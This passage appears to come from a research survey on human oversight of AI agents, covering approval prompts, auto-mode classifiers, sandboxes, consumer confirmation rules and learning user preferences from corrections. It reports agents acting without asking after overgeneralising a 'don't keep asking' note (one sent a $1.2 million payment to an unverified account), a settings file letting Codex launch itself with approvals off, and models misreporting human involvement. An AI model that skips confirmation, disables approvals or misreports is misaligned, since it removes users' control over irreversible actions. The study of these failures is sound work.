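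Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than chat (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3) and about as easy to use. They spent less of the session just reading output (34%, compared with 54%) and more of it correcting output (15%, compared with 3%). But they didn't find the results more useful, and their research questions were open-ended, so the results couldn't be scored against a right answer.

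In the lab, participants gave the agent nearly every step, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week and kept more work for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading. One often kept the plan's last step, which covered what was new in the project, reasoning that nobody had done it before and the agent couldn't be trusted with it.

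### What to show at a check

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also studied what helps people find errors in an agent's finished work. They gave 12 people three kinds of summary: a flowchart of what the agent did, a version built around citations, and a "specification" that set out what the task required. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look orderly whether or not each step was done properly.

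The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with Magentic-UI's usual display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the usual display. The study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy because it had so few participants, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how much users like it.

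Full action logs have the opposite problem, since people get lost in them or believe them too readily. In the pizza task, one participant believed the log when it said three items had been added to the cart, although the browser showed two. Many participants preferred screenshots, though some found them repetitive. Showing text and visuals together doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

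Users also can't spot an error from a screenshot if the result looks correct. In preparatory research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing coding agents, participants often decided whether to look further based on whether the result visibly worked. An itinerary for the wrong week can look correct, so a checkpoint should show where the agent got the dates, just as a permission prompt should.

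### Grouping steps, pausing and amending

Grouping an agent's actions under headings makes a long run easier to search. Zhou and colleagues suggest letting users check whole groups before single steps. If an error makes everything after it wrong, a user who halves the remaining steps with each check can find the first bad step among 16 in four checks. They haven't tested this with people, and it works only if the user can tell from each group's result whether the work is still correct. For example, a user can't tell from the summary "hotel booked" that the booking is a night short.

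Cocoa let researchers choose whether the agent paused at a checkpoint or continued while they reviewed its work. Those who chose to pause wanted to fix a poor list of papers before the agent built on it. Others let the agent run because they could read one result while it produced the next, and could always go back. Letting it run is sensible for a literature search, where going back wastes only some computing. For other tasks, a harness could let the agent continue with work it can redo and hold everything else until the user replies.

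Most of the Magentic-UI participants didn't want to watch the agent work, and one said that watching "defeats the whole purpose". But some who left a task running and came back later found it hard to work out what had happened. Two suggested a short summary of where each task stood, and two wanted the agent to collect its questions and ask them in one interruption.

Four of the 12 wanted a third choice besides yes and no when the agent sought approval. An agent that gets only a "no" can tell that something is wrong but not what to do instead. Four also wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. Three complained that the system asked them to approve plan changes they had requested themselves. The harness could skip that approval if the new plan contains only what the user asked for, but it should ask again if the change also raises the fare.

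Letting people amend plans brings back the risk that they will spoil good ones. He et al. suggest showing, next to each step of the plan, the action the agent would take. With the currency plan, the user would have seen two transactions in the text but only one action beside it.

These controls may also suit some people much better than others. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared ordinary conversation with an interface that included checkpoints, rollback and changes of goal partway through. The 14 participants who later came back to try the interface on their own tasks had rated its workload 24.7 points lower than conversation's. The 23 who didn't come back had rated the two almost the same. A follow-up with volunteers, like the week with Cocoa, may therefore mostly reflect the experience of people who already like the tool.

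### Tasks of hours and many agents

These experiments used tasks of a few minutes, or sessions of an hour or two at most. The user still remembered what she had asked for and had little else to do. A user who returns after three hours of other work has to recall the task before she can judge anything, so each check takes longer than in the lab. She may also have changed her mind. Even in one-hour sessions, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people revise what they counted as a correct result as the agent worked, and a plan approved at the start can't reflect those changes. Interviews with working developers don't yet show how well checks work on longer tasks. The 17 people in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave their agents fairly small jobs, which made it easy to skip the monitoring and review the work afterwards.

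Experiments with a single agent can't measure how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose each agent needs a two-minute check every ten minutes. One person can then keep up with five agents at most, and only if the checks never coincide and she does nothing else. With more agents, some have to wait or she starts approving without looking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that research hasn't established when agents should ask for confirmation if one person supervises many of them. Of the experiments in this section, the Magentic-UI sessions came closest to testing this. People ran three short tasks at once, and about half the results were wrong.

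## Records and surveys of people using agents

Records from companies that run agents show what people approved, rejected and interrupted while doing their own jobs. In surveys, people say what they want an agent to ask them about.

### What people approve and what they reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, according to Anthropic. The company thinks many users approve prompts by reflex. An approval rate alone can't show this, but the 13.6% catch rate among the company's paid testers suggests it.

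Approval rates alone don't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose one prompt in 100 asks for something the user should refuse. An attentive user who refuses it, along with two harmless requests she would rather handle herself, approves 97%. A user who refuses three prompts at random also approves 97%, but lets nearly every bad action through. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which a reviewing model approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) from the coding agent Codex. Fatigue can't explain that rate, since the reviewer was a model, and most of the requests were simply acceptable.

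When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can accept it in one of two ways or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. The rejections behind the 39% figure therefore presumably include many plans that the user mostly liked. People who switch on planning also often do so because they want to read the plan, whereas a permission prompt arrives in the middle of other work. The gap between 3% and 39% shows that users readily push back on some kinds of check, but not that they reject the right plans. People in He and colleagues' experiment often failed to do so.

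Settings files are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing every command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so such a rule may allow much more than its author intended. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

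Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any Python command without asking, and one settings file always allowed it to launch another copy of itself with approvals off.

Narrow rules are safer, but they take work to maintain. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about customers, quotes an engineering manager at Garner Health who used to curate lists of approved commands by hand and still had combined commands rejected. Someone in that position could write a broad rule and still care about safety.

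### From approving steps to watching the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people's habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

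These two trends are consistent if users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rising interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. By default, the product then asked about every action, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people setting the tool up the way they always wanted it. The most experienced group is also unusual, because the study counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool or had a bad accident with it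 would mostly have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Users sometimes interrupt agents for reasons other than supervision. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%).

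Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the task. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Its reasons for stopping were mostly ordinary ones:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
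| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but the records include only the questions Claude asked. Unlike HiL-Bench, they can't be used to count the questions it should have asked. Anthropic notes that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions.

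On the API, the service that other companies use to build their own agents, people had some form of involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

After that study, Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. New users on those plans no longer start by approving every step, so the February figures describe a path that most people won't follow any more.

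People also watch agents less during longer runs. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when he needs to. One of his agents ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when nobody was awake to step in, and left three proposed code changes to review in the morning. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 115 software practitioners, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check its work after it finishes.

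### How automated review decides what reaches the user

In auto mode, most actions never reach the user. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes sets out the order in which Claude Code deals with each one:

1. The harness compares the action with the user's rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule brings up a permission prompt and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets it run. The harness ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any code, such as the one for Python.
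2. If no rule applies, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions for protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier. This second model compares the action with what the user has asked for and with a list of things to block, such as mass deletions and changes to live systems.
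4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason. It then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The user also gets a notification and can approve the blocked action so that the agent may retry it.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to permission prompts. Automated review resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

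If the agent has no way to show a prompt, a blocked action doesn't run, and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

The classifier also takes account of what the user says in the conversation. If she writes "wait until I review before deploying", it blocks deployments until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that her condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation to find her instruction, so the restriction can be lost when the harness condenses the text, as may have happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold. Permission given in conversation has to be specific. Telling Claude that it can overwrite a project's history doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch, and her approval normally covers only one such action.

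Anthropic's documentation notes that auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The classifier can't supply a missing answer, such as which planning meeting the employee meant. A user who turns on auto mode to avoid dozens of harmless permission prompts may therefore also miss a question she needed Claude to ask.

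Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit files and run commands freely, and only actions that would cross its boundary need approval. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users for all 720, and OpenAI says automated review usually reduces interruptions roughly 200-fold. The company describes the snapshot as illustrative because the proportions depend on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is.

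After repeated denials, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Codex instead ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A Codex user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse it again. OpenAI's Codex documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer, with automated review as an option.

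### Confirmation rules in consumer agents

Agents for everyday tasks differ in when they ask users to confirm. The table compares the rules in OpenAI's guide to connected apps, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and xAI's *Use Grok Bot*.

| Agent | Who reviews an ordinary action | What still needs the user | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | The user or an automatic check, depending on the setting | Under the "low-risk" setting, riskier actions may need confirmation | Count as riskier; ChatGPT may ask or refuse |
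| Claude in Chrome | An automatic check by default in its newer side panel | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations, changing permissions | Prohibited in every mode |
| Grok Bot | An automatic check | Anything the check picks out or the user has marked "Ask first" | xAI suggests an explicit rule |

The three products would therefore handle the employee's £640 ticket differently. Claude in Chrome would have to leave the purchase to her. ChatGPT might ask her or refuse. If she had set a rule for purchases, Grok Bot would show her the details and wait for her answer, and it might do so even if she hadn't.

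The companies broadly agree about which actions are sensitive. OpenAI's list of riskier actions and xAI's suggested rules both include sending messages, deleting data, changing permissions and spending money. They disagree more about whether the user's approval should be enough. Anthropic's browser agent won't permanently delete an email even if the user wants it to, and OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need extra safety review. For agents that a company's staff build in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says human approval is the default for any action that can change something.

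Products also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. xAI's Grok Bot waits for a reply if the user is in the chat. If a scheduled routine triggered the request, it expires after about ten minutes, so a request from an overnight job can't stay open until morning.

### Harm with manual and automated review

Anthropic also compared what happened in real sessions under each kind of review. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant something easily undone, such as overwriting a scratch file, and a 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

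At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These aren't rates for ordinary use, because they cover only sessions that safety systems had flagged as suspicious. Across all sessions, serious unrequested harm could even be more common in auto mode than in manual mode. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 300 auto mode sessions, such harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 80 of every million auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged under each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

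Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual review for the most dangerous work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure, and verifies each action by hand. Manual sessions may therefore contain more opportunities for production-level damage, however well people review them. Other differences could favour manual review. For instance, auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one.

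It isn't clear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions a person had looked at. About half of command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands, so some of those actions may have run without a prompt. If so, part of the gap between manual and auto mode comes from broad rules that don't apply in auto mode, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how well people read prompts.

A model did the grading and may have misjudged what users had asked for, particularly when their requests were vague. The result still has some value as evidence because it comes from real work and agrees with the tester experiment, though the same company conducted both studies. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that automated review is better than constant approvals but points out that it still misses some dangerous commands.

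### What people say they want

Surveys of workers mostly ask about whole tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford study, asked people to rate tasks from their own occupation by how much they would like an AI to take over completely and how much human involvement they wanted. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that the ratings of human involvement covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations and used five levels, from full automation to essential human control. It concludes from this and similar research that workers have coherent preferences, which vary with the task, the person and the setting. A worker's rating for "arrange travel" would help a developer decide how closely to involve her, but it is too general to determine whether the agent should ask before choosing the hotel.

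*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring individual decisions. Its participants imagined an assistant that needed their data for tasks such as planning a trip or banking. For each kind of data, they could always share it, never share it, or allow or refuse it this time only and be asked again next time. In a quarter of the questions, the task didn't require the data. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises the study's results from 203 people in the US. Few requests got the same answer from everyone, and the same person would share their location with one app but not another, so a single default would annoy many people and expose other people's data.

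*Let the Agent Do It?* asked software practitioners about the prompts they see at work. Of the 107 who answered those questions:

- 98.1% were more comfortable granting permission to read than other kinds of access, and 81.3% were more likely to say yes if the access had clear limits.
- 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect.
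- 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, 58.9% to email or other personal information, and 56.1% to full administrator rights. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely.
- 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

When deciding how to answer, practitioners considered not only the type of action but also whether the request fitted the task, how broad the access was and whether they could recover from a mistake. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the whole C drive, said he asks why a deletion is necessary and, if there is a good reason, prefers to do it himself.

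### Wishes and behaviour

In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real share is probably higher, since people tend to overestimate their diligence. One interviewee who reads every request called it exhausting, and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

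The usage records suggest that some of these wishes are hard to keep. Most surveyed practitioners would never let an agent access sensitive data, yet a rule that allows all Python commands lets it open any file the user can. The survey and the records cover different people, so it is unknown how many people hold this view and also have such a rule. Someone could easily do both without noticing, because the rule mentions Python and not private files.

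Before the simulated day in Yan's experiment began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the actions they would later see. Among those who then approved every action themselves, the outcome matched the earlier answer only about 75% of the time. Writing rules in advance didn't improve the match. Of the 23 people whose rule for private data was "ask", 17 let the assistant read their private messages when it asked, though the task didn't require it. People in all three groups felt highly in control, including the group that wrote rules, which blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

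This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because wanting to be asked is different from wanting to refuse. A user who chooses "ask" for purchases and then approves each one has got what she wanted. Her approvals show that she was willing to allow each purchase when asked, but not that she would have been content for the agent to go ahead without asking. A developer who treated a run of approvals as standing permission could easily get her wishes wrong.

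Some people who use automated review every day still insist on being asked about particular actions. The manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like Claude to act on his behalf with them. The engineer at Nuro returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. Anthropic picked these customers for a product post, so they may not be typical, but their exceptions are close to what the survey respondents said they watch for. Such exceptions needn't cause many prompts in coding work. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of API actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and nearly half of all the actions were software engineering. But an assistant that only answers email would have to ask before almost every reply if it followed the Garner manager's rule about messages.

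## Experiments on learning a user's preferences from corrections

The Garner manager's rule about messages works because he set it himself. Most people say "not that one" when their agent gets something wrong, without writing a rule, and expect it to do better next time.

An agent can learn from a correction without retraining its model. After the correction, the harness saves a short note in ordinary language, such as "prefers aisle seats". Deciding what the note should say is the hard part. When the next task begins, the harness searches for saved notes that resemble the new request and adds them to the context.

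### One rejected flight

Suppose the agent proposes a flight on Monday at 6 a.m. for £300, and the employee replies "No, not that one." She may dislike early flights, have to be at home on Monday mornings, or think £300 is too much. For her next trip, the airline has three flights: Tuesday at 6 a.m. for £100, Monday at 11 a.m. for £120, and Tuesday at 11 a.m. for £300. The agent books the cheapest flight that its note allows.

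| What the agent noted | What it books next | When that is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "No early flights" | Monday, 11 a.m., £120 | She needs to be at home on Monday mornings |
| "Not on Mondays" | Tuesday, 6 a.m., £100 | She dislikes early flights |
| "Not at that price" | Tuesday, 6 a.m., £100 | She dislikes early flights |

Two of the notes lead to the same ticket, so for this booking the agent only needs to ask whether 6 a.m. on Tuesday would suit her. But a "yes" would still leave it unsure about Mondays and prices on later trips. "Was it the time, the day or the price?" takes about as long to answer and settles all three. It also lets her give a reason the agent hadn't considered. She may mind 6 a.m. only on Mondays, or she may have had a dinner the night before, in which case the agent shouldn't infer any lasting preference.

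### Learning from edits, answers and corrections

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) studies the corrections people already make when they edit an agent's drafts. These edits reflect preferences the user hasn't stated. The paper presents a framework, PRELUDE, in which the agent must infer these preferences, and an algorithm, CIPHER, that infers them and applies them to later drafts. CIPHER outperformed the methods it was compared with on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user. Researchers have since studied agents that take actions rather than write drafts, let agents ask questions as well, and tried to record how broadly each correction applies.

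Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine questions and corrections in a method called PAHF, which repeats three steps for every task:

1. The agent searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and no note resolves it, the agent asks one question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the user says so. A language model decides whether her reply contains anything about her preferences ("thank you" doesn't) and condenses it into a note. If a similar note exists, the model merges the two. Otherwise it adds a new one.

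Asking helps only when the agent knows it is unsure. Suppose it has noted "no early flights" because the employee used to take her son to school, and he has since changed schools. The agent sees nothing unclear in her next request, so it doesn't ask, and it passes over a cheap 6 a.m. flight that she would now be happy to take. Only her reaction can show that the note is out of date. But the agent has to make a mistake before it can learn from a correction. If it had no notes about her, it would book a flight she doesn't want, which a question would have prevented.

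Liang, Kruk and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose the user's preferences change K times over T tasks, a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous, and the agent can ask k questions about each of those, with m possible answers per question. If it also learns from corrections, its expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of

K + γT / mᵏ

The first term counts one mistake per change, after which the correction fixes the agent's behavior. The second counts the errors that remain after the agent's questions, each of which divides the chance of an error by m. An agent that ignores corrections can do far worse. If the user switches from one option to another at a random moment, such an agent gets at least about a quarter of its tasks wrong on average, however long it works for her.

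The proof assumes that the user's answers are true and that every correction identifies the right action. A correction such as "Not that one" doesn't identify the right action, and Tang and colleagues found that people's corrections often leave out the relevant fact. An agent may therefore need to ask a question after making a mistake as well as before acting.

### How PAHF did when preferences changed

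Liang, Kruk and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In one, a robot fetched and put away things for 40 users whose preferences depended on the circumstances. One user, Alex, liked black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy. In the other, an agent shopped for 20 users and had to choose one of three products or buy nothing. A product was acceptable only if all its features were, and many of the unacceptable products had just one unacceptable feature. GPT-4o ran the agent and simulated the users, except that a separate program judged the purchases.

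The agents first learned from feedback and then did new test tasks without any. Next the researchers changed the users' preferences (drowsy Alex now wanted an energy drink) and repeated both steps. The table gives the share of test tasks the agents got right.

| Agent | Robot, first test | Robot, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
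| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After people's preferences changed, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. It treated its notes as reliable, so it stopped asking and kept serving people what they used to like. The shopping tasks are a weaker test of outdated notes, because every agent with a memory did better after the change than before it. This may be because the agents had practised for twice as long by then.

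Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised success by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, but this understates their value, because success was tested after the learning and questions mainly prevented mistakes during it. Those mistakes matter little when the agent brings the wrong drink, but much more when it buys a non-refundable ticket. An agent faces the same trade-off on a single task when it chooses between asking first and being corrected later.

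### TellOnce: rules with a stated range

An agent can read a note about a user's preference and still ignore it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using two months of one person's sessions with coding agents. They collected cases in which the user had corrected an agent, for example for leaving debug files behind, and gave six models 19 related tasks in which 29 such preferences applied. Without any notes, the models followed 31.6% of the preferences. They followed 42.5% with Mem0, a widely used memory system, and 55.0% with all the rules written out in the context. They reached 70.1% only when each rule also specified where it applied and how to check it, and the system checked the agent's work as it went.

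TellOnce builds such rules automatically. When the user gives feedback, a language model looks for a requirement that should outlast the current task and works out its scope, conditions and exceptions. It must support each change to the rules with the user's own words. It then compares the requirement with the existing rules and reuses, revises or replaces one of them, or adds a new one. Where it can, it also writes a check and tests it on invented examples that obey and break the rule before using it. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send a draft back to the agent for revision.

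The system also separates exceptions from lasting changes. If the employee has a rule against early flights and says "take the 6 a.m. this time", the rule stays unchanged. If she says "early flights are fine from now on", TellOnce revises it. If she rejects a 6 a.m. Monday flight with "not that one", TellOnce can't determine whether her objection applies to other flights, so it creates no rule. It searches the session for clues but doesn't ask her. This avoids a false rule about Mondays, but the agent may well offer her another 6 a.m. flight next month.

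Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested this decision on 192 written instructions. The model accepted 113 of the 120 that should have become rules, rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task, and held back on all 24 that didn't make clear when the rule should apply. Claude Haiku 4.5 held back on only 18 of those 24, so the results depended on the model.

In the main experiment, three simulated users corrected agents on practice tasks. The researchers then froze what the agents had learned and tested them on new tasks without corrections. One set of tasks was travel planning, and the other, ClawArena, had long office-style scenarios in which the information keeps changing. The table shows the share of requests on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the three rival systems.

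| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as plain text | The same with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
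| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

On travel planning, well-written rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the checks removed less than three more points. On ClawArena, the checks removed a further 15 or 16 points. But GPT-6 Luna both ran TellOnce's checks and scored the results, so an agent that revised its answer until it passed the checks was presumably more likely to get a good score from the same model. The plain-text rules had no such advantage and still beat PGMem in all six rows, though narrowly in two, so the evidence for writing rules this way is stronger than the evidence for checking answers against them.

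The agents completed about as many tasks with TellOnce as without it. On a separate set of coding tasks, feedback about how to do the work better also carried over. GPT-5.6 Sol's average quality score rose from 37.0 to 38.6 on its first attempt, and from 62.8 to 68.2 after more conversation with the user.

### Preferences about being asked

A user who tells an agent "No flights before nine" is expressing a preference about the result, while "Don't ask me about each booking separately" expresses a preference about the interaction. An agent can satisfy either one while violating the other. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes what users want from how they like to communicate, and notes that people can state or imply both kinds of preference.

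*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 aspects of interaction on which users differ. One is confirmation, which has three settings. A user may want to approve every action, approve related actions together, or have the agent go ahead without asking. For the London trip, the employee would get separate requests for the flight, the hotel and the transfers, one request for all three, or no request. The other aspects include how much the agent explains, whether it collects missing information all at once or bit by bit, and whether it retries silently after an error.

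GPT-4.1 played users who showed these preferences without naming them, for example by getting impatient when the agent stopped to confirm. Four models did 283 tasks with and without a sample of the user's earlier conversations. With the sample, ratings of how well the agent matched the user's preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 32% and Kimi K2 by 4%. The four models also gave the ratings, but five volunteers who rated 20 of the conversations broadly agreed with them. Some of the gain may come from the instructions, because only the agents with the sample were told that needless messages to the user would count against them.

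These preferences are hard for agents to retain over months. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MemPABench, a longer test built by the same researchers. Four simulated users worked with an agent for 99 sessions spread over four months of their work and private lives. At each test point the agent had to choose a setting, such as whether to confirm or act alone. Agents without memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, close to the 45.2% expected from guessing. Three systems that search a store of past exchanges did no better. An agent that kept its notes in one file and read the whole file each time reached 59.2%.

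The search systems seem to fail because they look for notes that resemble the request. Across 334 sampled decisions, they gave the agent a relevant preference only 7 times. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. When a similar occasion came up, one system retrieved the reminder but not the objection. A search for "flight to London" will likewise find the employee's earlier flights more readily than her complaint about being asked too often. A harness could avoid this by always loading the few notes about how she wants the agent to work with her.

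### Rules applied too widely

Permission to skip a question is particularly risky to overgeneralise. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent stopped to confirm, the scripted user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions where much more was at stake and where looking around would have given the agent a reason to ask before acting.

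Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without asking in less than 1% of cases. With a note, Sonnet did so in about 80% of cases and Opus in 49–58%. Although the notes came only from coding tasks, they were as harmful in everyday tasks as in coding. In one case, the note led an agent to send a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

Part of the problem is how agents write notes. Of 599 notes rated, 93% were broader than what the user had said, and many turned a remark about one clean-up into a rule for all future sessions. But agents also overgeneralise when they read. Given the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still acted without asking in 10–60% of cases. Notes that looked broader didn't reliably do more harm, so reviewing the wording isn't enough. The researchers designed these situations to bring out the failure, and the rates in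 ordinary use are surely lower. Still, the results are a good reason for the harness to require approval for irreversible actions whatever the notes contain. For example, if the employee tells her agent not to bother her about seats, it should still ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

Agents also wrongly apply preferences from one part of a user's life to another. In MemPABench, some users wanted different treatment at work and at home, and an agent scored only if it got both right. The agent with the notes file did so in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. There were only 18 such pairs, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that the file helped. In about a quarter of cases, the agent had learned the preference for one context and used it in both. For example, one user said "one task at a time" in a private session, and the agent filed this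 under general rules and then followed it at work.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found agents applying one user's preference to other people and to shared decisions. If the employee books travel for a colleague, the employee's "no early flights" preference shouldn't determine when the colleague flies. *PairPref* (2026) offers a way to test for such errors by keeping the preference and request the same and changing only the situation.

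### Outdated and conflicting rules

The notes file helped agents keep up with changing preferences in MemPABench. They chose correctly both before and after a change 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% without memory, but agents that were told the current preference got 98% right. Even with a newer note, an agent may still act on an older one. In *MemSyco-Bench*, an agent recognised that a user now wanted material on Indian classical music and recommended some, but still tied it to her old interest in Pacific Island rhythms.

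Recording the reason for a rule could help an agent recognize when to ask again. If it records "no Monday flights before nine, because she takes her son to school" instead of "no early flights", it has grounds to check whether the rule still applies during the school holidays.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the employee has told her agent on separate occasions to avoid early flights and never to spend more than £150, but the only flight under £150 leaves at 6 a.m. Both corrections were right, but they don't show which matters more to her. TellOnce gives the user's current instructions priority over its learned rules, which helps if she has mentioned price today but not if both rules are old. The agent should then ask her to choose and store the answer as an exception ("early flights are fine if nothing else is under £150"). The experiments hardly test such conflicts. Each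 simulated user in PrefIx had a single preference, and Liang, Kruk and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to deal with inconsistent feedback.

It can be hard for an agent to find the rule that a correction should revise. TellOnce chose both the right kind of update and the right rule to change for 13 of 16 real corrections, and most of its errors came when several rules were closely related. As its collection grew from 47 rules to 497, the share of rules relevant to a task that it found fell from 93% to 80%, and the share of the rules it selected that were relevant fell from 85% to 70%. After a few years of corrections, an agent might therefore miss some of the rules it had learned and apply others where they aren't relevant.

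### When the user says nothing

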